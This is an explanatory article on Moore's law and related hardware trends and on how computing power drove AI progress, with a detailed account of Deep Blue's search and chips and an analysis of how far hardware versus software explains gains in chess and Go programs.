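# Moore's law and the growth of computing power behind AI, from Deep Blue to deep learning

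## What is Moore's law, and how does it make computing cheaper?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, with little increase in the chip's cost. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, published the first version in 1965. Computers beat the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and after 2012 deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, became the main method of artificial intelligence (AI). A common explanation for these advances is that computation became cheap enough for machines to do well what they had once done badly. How far that is true depends partly on the meaning of "Moore's law", because people use the name for several trends that moved together for decades and diverged in the early 2000s.

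### Moore's two forecasts

A transistor is an electronic switch. A voltage on its control terminal turns the current between two other terminals on or off. Engineers wire a few transistors together into a circuit that computes a simple function, such as AND, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. They combine these circuits to build adders, multipliers, memories and whole processors. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds all these transistors and the wiring between them on one piece of silicon.

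Manufacturers make all the transistors on a chip together, by printing patterns onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that they later cut into chips. The cost of a finished wafer depends mainly on its area and the number of processing steps, and much less on how many transistors it holds. A transistor that takes up half the area therefore costs roughly half as much.

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965), then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, treated the growth of chips as a question of cost. On a simple chip, adding components lowers the cost of each one almost in proportion, because more of them share the same silicon and package. Past some point, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the number of components that minimized this cost at 50 for 1965. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and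 he saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975 (ten doublings of 64 give 65,536). The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes an internal paper in which he based the forecast on a line through just five points, for the years 1959 to 1964.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, revisited the trend in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). He found that complexity had roughly doubled every year since 1959, a rise of about 65,000-fold, and split the rise into three factors. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines and spacings had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these explained a 640-fold rise, leaving a factor of about 100 for what he called circuit and device cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Moore expected larger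 chips and finer lines to continue as before, but he thought cleverness could add only perhaps another factor of four. He therefore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years or so by the end of the decade. This is plausible from his figures, since the 640-fold rise from larger chips and finer lines alone, over 16 years, is a doubling every 1.7 years.

The slower forecast lasted. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) gives a doubling time of about 1.8 years for the transistor counts of microprocessors between 1971 and 2006. Moore's 1965 paper counted all components, including resistors and diodes, on the chip with the lowest cost per component, while the later definition in Intel's *Press Kit* covers only transistors. The popular version, in which computing performance doubles every 18 months,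 came not from Moore but from David House, an Intel executive who combined the growing number of transistors with their growing speed.

Moore extrapolated the rate of doubling from a handful of chips, and the industry then adopted it as a target; no law of physics sets it. Koomey and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick's description of the law as partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers used it as the benchmark for their own rate of innovation. A chip company that expected its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years had to plan and spend to do the same. The trend could therefore end if companies stopped investing enough or if silicon reached its physical limits.

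### Doubling times

Growth at a constant rate has a simple description. Let g be the factor by which a quantity multiplies each year. It has doubled after T years when g multiplied by itself T times equals 2, and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln g.

If a quantity doubles every T years, its annual growth factor g is 2 raised to the power 1/T. For a doubling time of two years, g is the square root of 2, or about 1.41, so the quantity grows about 41% a year. It doubles five times in a decade, growing 32-fold. Small differences in T have a large effect over long periods. Moore's original one-year doubling gives 1,024-fold growth in a decade, 32 times as much as two-year doubling.

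### Four trends under one name

Transistors are the raw material of computing, but users notice speed, which until the early 2000s mostly meant how fast a single processor could carry out one instruction after another. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by a US National Research Council committee of experts, estimated that this speed grew about 100-fold per decade before 2004. For the period after 2004, it put growth at about twofold per decade, a figure that was partly a forecast and was based on the processor's clock rate. Transistor counts kept rising exponentially, so Moore's law seemed to nearly stop in 2004 only to people who took it to mean faster processors.

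A third trend is in energy efficiency. Koomey and colleagues collected data on computers from 1946 onward, divided the number of computations each could perform in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour, and found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.57 years up to 2009. The trend, now called Koomey's law, began before the chip was invented. Between 1946 and 1958, when computers ran on vacuum tubes, efficiency doubled every 1.35 years. Koomey later re-examined the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years after 2000, a slowdown hidden by fitting a single trend line to six decades of data. In a 2016 article in Electronic Design, Koomey and the engineer Sam Naffziger wrote that doubling every year and a half brings a 100-fold gain in a decade, while doubling every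 two and a half years brings only a 16-fold gain.

For someone buying computation, the most important trend is price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys after adjusting for inflation. More transistors, faster clocks and lower energy use all raise it, but it also depends on what the manufacturer charges. A chip with twice the speed at twice the price has the same price-performance. The National Research Council estimated that processor performance rose about 10,000-fold in the last two decades of the twentieth century without a substantial increase in cost, so price-performance must have risen by close to 10,000-fold as well.

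| Trend | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per microprocessor | 1971–2006 | 1.8 years | 1.47× | 47× |
| Speed of one processor | before 2004 | about 1.5 years | 1.58× | about 100× |
| Speed of one processor | from 2004, partly forecast | about 10 years | 1.07× | about 2× |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years | 1.56× | 83× |
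| Computations per kilowatt-hour | after 2000 | 2.6 years | 1.31× | 14× |
| Operations per dollar, one processor | 1980–2000 | about 1.5 years | 1.58× | about 100× |

### Dennard scaling

These trends kept together for so long because of a property of transistors that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If an engineer shrinks a transistor and lowers its voltage in the same proportion, the smaller transistor switches faster and uses so much less power that the chip runs no hotter. Moore had made a similar point in 1965, noting that smaller dimensions would allow higher speed for the same power per unit area. The National Research Council's *Power Is Now Limiting Growth in Computing Performance* (2011), a chapter on the physics, works through one generation of chips, in which every dimension shrinks by a factor κ (kappa) of about 1.4:

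1. Each transistor is 1.4 times shorter and 1.4 times narrower, so it takes up half the area, and twice as many fit on the chip.
2. The wires between transistors are shorter too. Their capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change their voltage, falls by 1.4.
3. The engineer lowers the supply voltage by 1.4. The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by 1.4 cubed, or about 2.7.
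4. The smaller transistor switches 1.4 times faster, and the clock that sets the pace of the chip can run 1.4 times faster.
5. Power is energy per switching event times events per second. For each transistor it falls by 2.7 and rises by 1.4, which leaves half.

Twice as many transistors at half the power each give off the same heat per square millimetre. In symbols, taking the number of transistors per unit area, the capacitance, the clock rate and the square of the voltage in that order:

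κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ)² = 1

A chip with twice the transistors, each running 1.4 times faster, could in principle do 2.8 times the work for about the same size, cost and power consumption.

Lowering the voltage was the step that failed. A transistor that is switched off holds electrons back with an energy barrier. Engineers describe the barrier's height by the threshold voltage, the voltage on the control terminal at which the transistor turns on. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, so a few always get over the barrier and leak through. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold drops, by about tenfold for every 100 millivolts, according to the National Research Council. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage hardly mattered, but cutting them to 300 would multiply it by about 100,000. Shrinking the transistor doesn't help, because the spread of energies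 depends on temperature.

By the 90-nanometre generation of chips, which reached the market around 2004, leakage accounted for a noticeable part of total power. The threshold voltage could go no lower, and the supply voltage could not fall much either, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two. Dennard himself, with Cai and Kumar, calculated in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006) that with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts, lowering both voltages again would increase the total power needed for a given performance. But if the voltage stays constant while transistors shrink and clocks speed up, power per unit area doubles with each generation.

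Dennard scaling has no exact end date. Koomey puts it at about 2000, the National Research Council at 2004, and many accounts at 2005 or a little later. Part of the reason is that the industry had never followed the rule closely. Supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Designers also raised clock rates faster than transistors were speeding up, by giving the processor less to do in each clock cycle. A cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic switching delays at the end of the 1980s and only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. Power per chip rose throughout, and by the time voltages stopped falling, it was already close to the roughly 130 watts that air cooling can remove.

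### From faster clocks to more processors

Once heat limited a chip's power, chips could perform more operations per second only by using less energy on each one. Fast single processors used energy inefficiently. According to the National Research Council, if Intel's Pentium 4 and older i486 were built in the same technology, the Pentium 4 would run about six times faster but consume 23 times more power, which means about four times as much energy per instruction. Doubling the number of transistors in a single processor also improved its performance by only about 50%. Two simpler processors side by side can do twice the work of one, provided that the work divides into two parts.

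Designers therefore stopped chasing clock speed and put several processors on each chip. Dennard and colleagues estimated the gains over two generations, from 65-nanometre to 32-nanometre chips. With a modest cut in voltage, four times as many processors could run on the same total power, each about 32% faster. Total throughput would be 5.3 times as high, compared with about 8 times under the old rule. The estimate assumed that manufacturers could control small differences between transistors, which were a serious problem at the time.

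Moore's law, in its strict sense, thus continued after Dennard scaling ended. Transistor counts kept rising after 2004, and designers limited heat by holding clock rates nearly still and leaving parts of the chip idle at any moment. The Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law depended on Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would otherwise eventually melt. That is right for the earlier decades, when clock rates kept climbing.

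Many programs are hard to divide among parallel processors. If a tenth of a program's work has to run in sequence, adding processors can never make the program more than ten times faster. In 2011 the National Research Council knew of no alternative to parallel computing for sustaining growth, and of no convincing general method for programming parallel computers. Neural networks turned out to be unusually well suited to parallel computing, because training or running one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The entries of the result don't depend on each other, so a machine can calculate them at the same time.

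The hardware for this already existed in the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip first made to draw images on a screen. Drawing an image requires the same simple arithmetic for millions of dots, so a GPU has many small arithmetic units, while an ordinary processor has a few complex ones. GPUs and similar chips are now the main hardware for AI. They can use additional transistors to do more arithmetic per second without a much faster clock, so AI could keep benefiting from Moore's law after the speed of single processors had stalled.

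### Measuring compute and what it buys

"Compute" is the usual word in AI for the amount of calculation done or available. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is an addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a full day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The unit suits neural networks better than chess machines, because searching through chess moves involves little floating-point arithmetic. Chess programmers usually count the positions examined per second instead.

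For games there is also a good measure of what the compute achieves. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, assigns each player a number such that the difference d between two ratings predicts the result. The stronger player's expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, and ratings are comparable only among players who have played each other or have opponents in common. A program that has played only other programs may be rated well above or below what it would earn against people.

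AI systems use compute at two stages, training and run time. Training compute is the total number of operations developers use to adjust a model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) until it performs well on its training data. Run-time compute is what the finished system uses each time it chooses a move or gives an answer. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token, or piece of a word, in the training text, while running it takes about two FLOP per parameter for every token it handles. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, so training uses as much compute as 30 billion such answers.

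Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied almost entirely on run-time compute. People wrote and tuned most of its rules for judging a position, and the machine then examined an enormous number of positions in the few minutes it had for each move. A faster chip improved its play directly because it could look further ahead in the same time. Modern AI models depend heavily on training compute, so cheaper operations help them mainly by letting developers train larger networks on more data. Some systems rely on both kinds of compute. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined trained networks with a search during play, and recent language models often work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which can multiply the run-time compute of a reply many times over.

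## How did Deep Blue get its computing power?

Deep Blue searched an average of 126 million chess positions a second in the match it won against Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Ten years earlier, its predecessor ChipTest had searched about 400,000. This 315-fold increase was about ten times the 32-fold growth that doubling every two years would produce. Faster chips account for only a small part of the increase. IBM ran 480 chess chips at once, and most of the extra transistors on each chip went into judging positions better.

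### Searching the tree of moves

In 1997 chess programs still followed a design that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, set out in 1949. The program starts from the position on the board and generates every legal move, then every reply to each move, and so on. This produces a tree that branches at every ply, or move by one player. No program can follow all the branches to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there with a formula called an evaluation function, usually in units of a pawn. It then works back to the current position. When it is the computer's turn, a position gets the highest score among the positions one ply later. When it is the opponent's turn, it gets the lowest, because the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the computer. This procedure is called the minimax algorithm, and the program plays the move with the highest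 score.

The search tree grows quickly with depth. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, estimated that a typical position has about 38 moves. A minimax search 12 plies deep would therefore visit 38¹² positions, or about 9 × 10¹⁸. At Deep Blue's speed, that would take more than 2,000 years.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with far less work. Suppose the program has found one move that keeps the game level and turns to a second that leaves its queen undefended. As soon as it finds a reply that wins the queen, it can drop the second move without looking at the opponent's other replies, because the move is already worse than the first. To be sure that the reply works, the program has to check all of its own answers to it. In these parts of the tree, the program therefore considers one move at one ply and all 38 at the next, so the tree grows 38-fold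 every two plies, or by a factor of √38, about 6, per ply. A twelve-ply search then covers roughly 38⁶, or 3 × 10⁹, positions, which takes 24 seconds at Deep Blue's speed.

Alpha-beta pruning works best when the program tries good moves first. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, notes that a program that always tried the worst move first would search as large a tree as plain minimax. The chips therefore generated captures before other moves, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones.

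If each ply multiplies the work by six, a machine that is s times faster can search deeper in the same time by

extra plies = ln s / ln 6.

Doubling the speed adds about 0.4 of a ply to the search depth, and a tenfold speed-up adds 1.3. The 315-fold speed gain from ChipTest to Deep Blue added only 3.2 plies.

Stopping every line at the same depth also causes mistakes. If the search ends just after the computer has taken a knight, the evaluation counts the knight as won even when the opponent can recapture on the next move. Programs therefore add a quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth but looks only at captures and a few other forcing moves until the position settles. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. The quiescence search made the tree only two to four times larger,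 whereas four more plies make it about a thousand times larger, so good search methods could improve play as much as decades of faster hardware.

### From ChipTest to Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu began the project in 1985 as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. In six months he designed a chip with 35,925 transistors that only generated chess moves. Another student, Thomas Anantharaman, connected it to a chess program on a workstation, and the combined system searched 50,000 positions a second. The two of them and two fellow students then built ChipTest from parts scrounged from other projects, worth at most about $1,000. Its successor, Deep Thought, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, the first time a machine had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament.

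IBM hired Hsu and his fellow student Murray Campbell in 1989, and Joseph Hoane joined them the next year. Kasparov beat Deep Thought easily in two exhibition games in October 1989. He met the first version of Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. The match was level after four games, but he won the last two and took it 4–2. In the New York rematch of May 1997, the second version won 3.5–2.5. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, summarize the lineage:

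| System | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second | Groups of evaluation features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 | 1 |
| ChipTest-m | 1987 | 1 | 400,000 | 1 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000–2 million | 4 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million | 4 |
| Deep Blue I | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million | 32 |
| Deep Blue II | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million | 38 |

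### The 1997 machine

Deep Blue was an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer with 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. It searched the game tree in three layers. In a 12-ply search, a master processor searched the first four plies in software and distributed the resulting positions. All 30 processors then searched the next four plies, also in software. The chess chips searched the last four plies and ran the quiescence search beyond them. Because four plies multiply the number of positions by about a thousand, the software handled two thirds of the depth but less than 1% of the positions.

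This division let the team use its complicated methods where they took little computing time. The software looked further along forcing lines, in which one side has only one or two good replies, and followed some of them to about 40 plies. To guard against simple errors, the machine also searched every line to a minimum depth. Campbell and colleagues estimate that this full-width depth averaged 12.2 plies in three minutes, the average time for a move in a tournament game. Searching forcing lines more deeply typically reduced the full-width depth by two plies.

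Each chip was a complete chess machine. Its move generator was an array of 64 circuits, one for each square, wired together to match how the pieces move. All the pieces sent signals along their lines of attack at once, and a voting circuit picked the most promising capture. A chip needed about ten clock cycles per position, each lasting 40 to 50 nanoseconds, which works out to the 2 to 2.5 million positions a second that the team reported.

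The evaluation function recognized about 8,000 features, from a particular piece on a particular square to combinations of pawns, rooks and king. The value of a rook, for example, depended on whether pawns blocked its column, which pieces guarded the far end and how close the column was to the enemy king. The chip made a quick estimate in one clock cycle. It ran the full 11-cycle evaluation for only about 15% of positions, because in the others one side was usually so far ahead that the details could not matter.

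In an ordinary chess program, each new feature takes time to compute and so makes the search shallower. Deep Blue's chip evaluated a position in a fixed time, so the team could add features without slowing the search, as long as they fit on the chip. But the team could not add features once the chips were made. It could only change the weights, which set how much each feature counts, and it did so between games of the 1997 match.

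### Where the 315-fold gain came from

The best starting point for a comparison with Moore's law is ChipTest-m, which searched 400,000 positions a second in 1987 with one chip. The gain to 1997 splits into three factors:

| Step | Factor | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| ChipTest-m, one chip | | 400,000 |
| Faster chips | × 5 to 6.25 | 2 to 2.5 million |
| 480 chips in parallel | × 480 | 0.96 to 1.2 billion |
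| Losses in coordination | × 0.13 to 0.105 | 126 million |

Individual chips became only five or six times faster in ten years, well short of the 32-fold gain that doubling every two years would give. Together, the 480 chips ran at between a tenth and an eighth of their combined peak speed, doing the work of 50 to 63 chips at full speed.

These losses were large because a game tree is hard to divide. Alpha-beta pruning compares each new move with the best one found so far. If hundreds of processors start on different moves at once, they don't yet have a good score to compare against and waste effort on branches that a single processor would have skipped. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell explains that the system had to estimate a position's value before dividing the rest of the search among processors, or it would lose a huge amount of time.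 Processors had to wait for each other at these points. Some branches were also far larger than others, and the master processor became a bottleneck. In tests with 24 chips, Campbell and colleagues measured speeds about 7 times that of a single chip in positions full of forcing moves and 18 times in quiet ones. For the full machine they had only indirect evidence, which suggested an efficiency of 8% to 12%.

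Moore's law shows up more clearly in the number of transistors. Hsu's first move generator had 35,925, and the 1997 chip had about 1.5 million, or 42 times as many. Over the 11 years from 1986, that is a doubling about every two years. Most of the increase came from shrinking the smallest features from 3 microns to 0.6, which lets 25 times as many transistors fit in the same area. The team used most of the transistors for chess knowledge. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) reports that the evaluation function took up two thirds of the area of the first version of the new chip, and that the old chip had no evaluation function.

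The gain from parallel processing depended on money. Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the project, said in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (1996) that IBM had a machine in the same building with 128 processors, four times as many as Deep Blue then used. The team didn't use it because it was very expensive and doing so would have stopped all other research there. Hsu wrote in 1999 that anyone willing to pay could build a machine more than a hundred times faster than Deep Blue with the same chips. Deep Blue's speed in 1997 therefore reflects what IBM was willing to spend as well as the chip technology of the time. Campbell described Deep Blue as several years ahead of the curve for personal computers. Its tenfold lead over a two-year doubling is equivalent to nearly seven years of growth at that rate.

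The result also depends heavily on the starting year. From 1986, when the machine searched 50,000 positions a second, its speed grew 2,520-fold in 11 years, compared with 45-fold for a two-year doubling. It therefore appears to have beaten Moore's law by a factor of 56 instead of 10. The difference comes from an eightfold jump between 1986 and 1987, when Hsu replaced the workstation connection with a dedicated search engine. The chip hardly changed that year. It could already process up to two million moves a second, but the connection was holding it back, so starting from 1986 counts the removal of a bottleneck as part of the hardware trend.

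Deep Blue's chips did not use the best technology of 1997. Hsu estimated that a new design with 0.35-micron features could search about 30 million positions a second. With 0.18-micron features and four chess processors on one chip, he thought a single chip could be faster than the entire Deep Blue system.

### The supercomputer rating

TOP500's *SP P2SC 120 MHz* lists Deep Blue as the 259th fastest computer in the world in June 1997, at 11.38 gigaflops, or 11.38 billion FLOP/s. The ranking is based on Linpack, a test that times how fast a computer solves a large system of linear equations. The entry gives a theoretical peak of 15.36 gigaflops for 32 processors, two more than the team says played in the match. That is 0.48 gigaflops per processor, or four operations per tick of a 120-megahertz clock, so the peak doesn't include the chess chips, whose circuits did not do floating-point arithmetic.

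Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the chips' work on each position. This comes to about 5 trillion instructions a second at the match average of 126 million positions a second, 8 trillion at 200 million positions, and 40 trillion at the theoretical peak of a billion.

These figures are rough. In 1995 Hsu and his colleagues assumed only 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position for the first version of the chip. *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, a set of conference slides by Hsu, rates one chip at 25 to 100 billion instructions a second, or 10,000 to 40,000 per position. Across all these estimates, Deep Blue's match speed was equivalent to between 0.3 and 5 trillion instructions a second. Chess instructions differ from floating-point operations, but a chart that places Deep Blue at 11 gigaflops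 leaves out nearly all of the computing it used to beat Kasparov.

### Rating points for speed

The team estimated what more speed would achieve using a rule from Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories. In the early 1980s, Thompson had his chess machine Belle play against itself at different search depths. Each extra ply added about 200 Elo points, until the gains began to shrink at about eight plies. Hsu and his colleagues reported in 1995 that later games against people and machines had confirmed the 200-point gain, and that the expected shrinkage had not appeared on faster machines.

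Since searching one ply deeper takes six times the speed, 200 points per ply equals about 77 points per doubling of speed, or 257 per tenfold speed-up. The 1995 paper gives close to 100 points per doubling, which is a little generous. A rounder figure of 200 points per tenfold speed-up is on the cautious side, because an older program, Chess 4.5, gained more than that in the 1970s when it moved to a computer ten times faster. In 1990 the team applied the rule to a planned machine a thousand times faster than Deep Thought and estimated a gain of about 800 points.

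They used the same rule to work out how fast Deep Blue had to be:

1. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points above Deep Thought's in 1989.
2. He had studied the machine's games, and the team thought this could be worth another 200 points, which made a gap of 550.
3. At 200 points per ply, closing the gap would take about three more plies.
4. Three plies need 6³, or 216, times the speed. Deep Thought searched 700,000 positions a second, so its successor would need about 150 million.

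Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second in 1997 and won narrowly, which is only weak evidence for the rule. Hsu calculated that Deep Blue had performed at a rating of about 2875 against Kasparov's 2815, but warned against taking a rating from six games seriously. If Kasparov had won one of the games he lost, he would have won the match 3.5–2.5 and Deep Blue would have come out about 60 points below him. Deep Blue also had far more chess knowledge built in than Deep Thought. If that knowledge helped at all, and speed alone had added as much as expected under the rule, Deep Blue should have been clearly stronger than Kasparov.

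### Was it brute force?

A popular explanation of Deep Blue's 1997 victory is that it simply out-calculated Kasparov. Halfhill (1997) made this case in detail in *Searching for Deep Blue*, an article in the computer magazine BYTE. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion in three minutes. By IBM's estimate, Kasparov looked at about three a second and would have needed some 380 years to examine as many. Halfhill acknowledged that IBM had improved the program after the 1996 defeat, but concluded that Deep Blue won because IBM had doubled its speed.

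Campbell and colleagues wrote that Deep Blue's victory "was not the result of any one factor" and named the large search capacity, the selective search of forcing lines and the complex evaluation function as all critical. After the 1996 match, they judged the search good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation. They redesigned it on a new chip, raising the number of features from around 6,400 to more than 8,000. Some of the new features addressed specific problems in the games Kasparov had won. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin played practice games against the machine to expose more weaknesses, and the team then tried to work out what chess knowledge it lacked. Hsu thought more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team put the effort into chess knowledge instead.

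The scores of the two matches allow a rough check on Halfhill's claim. Deep Blue scored two points out of six in 1996, which corresponds to a performance 120 rating points below Kasparov, and 3.5 out of six in 1997, which corresponds to one about 60 rating points above him. That is an improvement of 180 rating points. By the team's rule, doubling the speed should add 77 to 100. That leaves about half of the improvement for better evaluation, better preparation and Kasparov's form, but with only six games in each match, the split could easily have been quite different. Campbell recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that he had thought a draw was the most likely result.

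A test in early 1997 gives better evidence that speed alone did not explain the machine's strength. A hardware fault had slowed a single chess chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, so it searched about as many positions a second as the fastest commercial program on a personal computer. The team played it against two of the top commercial programs, and it won all ten games. Hsu concluded, with about 95% confidence, that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger at equal search speed, though only in play between machines. The commercial programs had serious weaknesses in judging positions, and the chip exploited the same ones repeatedly.

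Even at equal search speed, the crippled chip was doing the work of several billion instructions a second if each position took up to 40,000 ordinary instructions, far more than a personal computer of 1997 could execute. It judged positions better because people had supplied it with chess knowledge and because its extra transistors let it apply that knowledge to millions of positions without slowing down. Knowledge and computing power are therefore hard to separate in Deep Blue. The team knew from experience that it needed both. Deep Thought had been fast enough to beat grandmasters in tournaments, but Hsu wrote in his slides that in a longer match a strong human player could find its weaknesses and keep exploiting them.

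## Did computer chess improve because of faster hardware or better programs?

Both mattered. Tests that vary the program and the machine separately attribute between about a quarter and 70% of the improvement to hardware. The estimates vary this widely because they depend on which programs and machines are compared, and on whether improvement is measured in rating points or speed. Plotting the strength of chess programs against their compute over six decades gives a higher figure, close to 90%, but this is probably too high because programmers were also improving the software during that time.

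### Six decades of ratings

The 90% figure rests on data that Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected on chess programs from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program played full games on an IBM mainframe, to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Their ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and the later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. They fitted a straight line to 31 systems, with C as the number of positions a system examined per second:

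Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀ C

A tenfold increase in compute goes with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling, which is close to the rule of thumb the Deep Blue team used for planning. The fitted line accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.88). For Go, Thompson and colleagues worked out ratings from the ranks of the programs' opponents and the handicap stones they gave, and measured compute in FLOP/s. Across 104 observations since 1990, they found almost the same slope, 246 points per tenfold increase, but far more scatter (R² = 0.49).

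Thompson and colleagues concluded that steady gains in performance need exponential growth in compute. On their trend line for chess, gaining 100 rating points takes 2.6 times the compute, 400 points takes 45 times and 800 points takes about 2,000 times. While Moore's law kept making computation cheaper, programs could gain a similar number of points every year without a matching rise in cost. If chips stopped getting cheaper, each further 242 points would cost ten times as much as the previous 242. They found the same pattern in weather prediction, where a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a drop of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts.

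For games, the conclusion depends partly on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, so a player with a 400-point lead expects to score ten times as much as the opponent. A 242-point gain multiplies this ratio by four, so the ratio grows roughly as compute to the power 0.6. Returns still diminish, but much more mildly than "exponential" suggests. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) makes the general point that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other.

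### The missing time term

Thompson and colleagues' equation for chess performance contains only compute, although program quality also rose over time. They interpret its R² of 0.88 to mean that compute explains 88% of the variation in performance, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. But compute grew by an average of 38% a year, so a tenfold increase took about seven years. Any improvements programmers made in those years also raised ratings, and the slope for compute includes most of that gain.

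The size of the error is easy to work out under a simple assumption. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute is really worth h points, and better programs add s points a year on any hardware. A regression on compute alone then gives

measured slope = h + s × r / g,

where g is the yearly growth in log₁₀ C, which is 0.14 for chess, and r is the R² between compute and the calendar year, which is 0.88. If s is 20 points a year, software adds about 126 points to the slope. A measured slope of 242 would then mean that h is only 116. In this invented case hardware adds 16 points a year and software 20, for a total of 36, and Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs actually gained 37.6. Their regression therefore can't rule out a history in which software did more than half the work.

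R² measures how closely the programs lie to the line, so it is also the wrong measure of compute's share of progress. Differences in strength between programs with the same compute lower R², whatever caused the long-run rise. Multiplying the yearly growth in compute by the slope gives a better estimate. In Go, this attributes about 74 of the 84 points gained per year to compute, or 88%, even though R² is only 0.49. In chess, it attributes 34 of 37.6 points, or 90%. These shares still include the software gains contained in the slope. The Go figure also mixes periods, since the ratings go back to the 1970s and the compute data only to 1990.

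| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Observations in the main regression | 31 | 104 |
| Elo per tenfold compute | 242 | 246 |
| R² | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Elo gained per year | 37.6 | 84 |
| Yearly growth in compute × slope | 34 | 74 |
| Elo per tenfold compute, using changes only | 93 (standard error 55) | 209 (standard error 37) |

Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that two rising trends can correlate without one causing the other, but they answer that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that compute improves results. For example, before the US weather agency asks for money for a faster machine, it can take a calculation that has to finish in one hour, run it for two, and see whether the forecast improves. The researchers also point out that organizations spent hundreds of millions of dollars on larger computers, which would make little sense if the extra compute did nothing. Both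 arguments are good evidence that compute helps, but they don't show how much of the past improvement it caused. Thompson and colleagues add that chess after 1997 may be an exception, because spending on chess computers peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, so there was less pressure to prove that more compute was worth the money.

Their appendix has a test that addresses the problem more directly by relating changes in rating to changes in compute, which removes any steady trend the two share. The Go result holds up well, at 209 points per tenfold increase in compute. The chess result drops to 93 points, significant at best at the 10% level, with an R² of 0.03. That is close to the 116 in the invented example, but the uncertainty runs from about zero to 200. The chess test is also odd because it has 82 observations, compared with 31 in the main regression, and a typical error nearly ten times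 as large. Thompson and colleagues note that the test is demanding because it counts only immediate effects, and programmers may need time to make use of new hardware. They conclude that half or more of the improvement came from computing power "(and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)", which is a weaker claim than saying hardware alone was responsible.

### Changing only the speed

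Ken Thompson measured the value of hardware more cleanly by keeping his program, Belle, fixed and changing how deeply it could search. He found a gain of 200 rating points per ply, or 257 per tenfold increase in speed, which agrees well with the regression. But Grace reports that this gain held only for versions rated between 1,400 and 2,000. The best programs had reached 2,000 by about 1980, so the Belle results suggest that faster hardware had a smaller effect for most of the later history.

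David Levy and Monroe Newborn, who wrote about the Belle tests, defended the 200-point figure by showing that the best programs had gained about 200 points for each ply that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace replies that better software would then have contributed roughly nothing in those 11 years, which is implausible. Their argument makes the same mistake as leaving time out of the regression.

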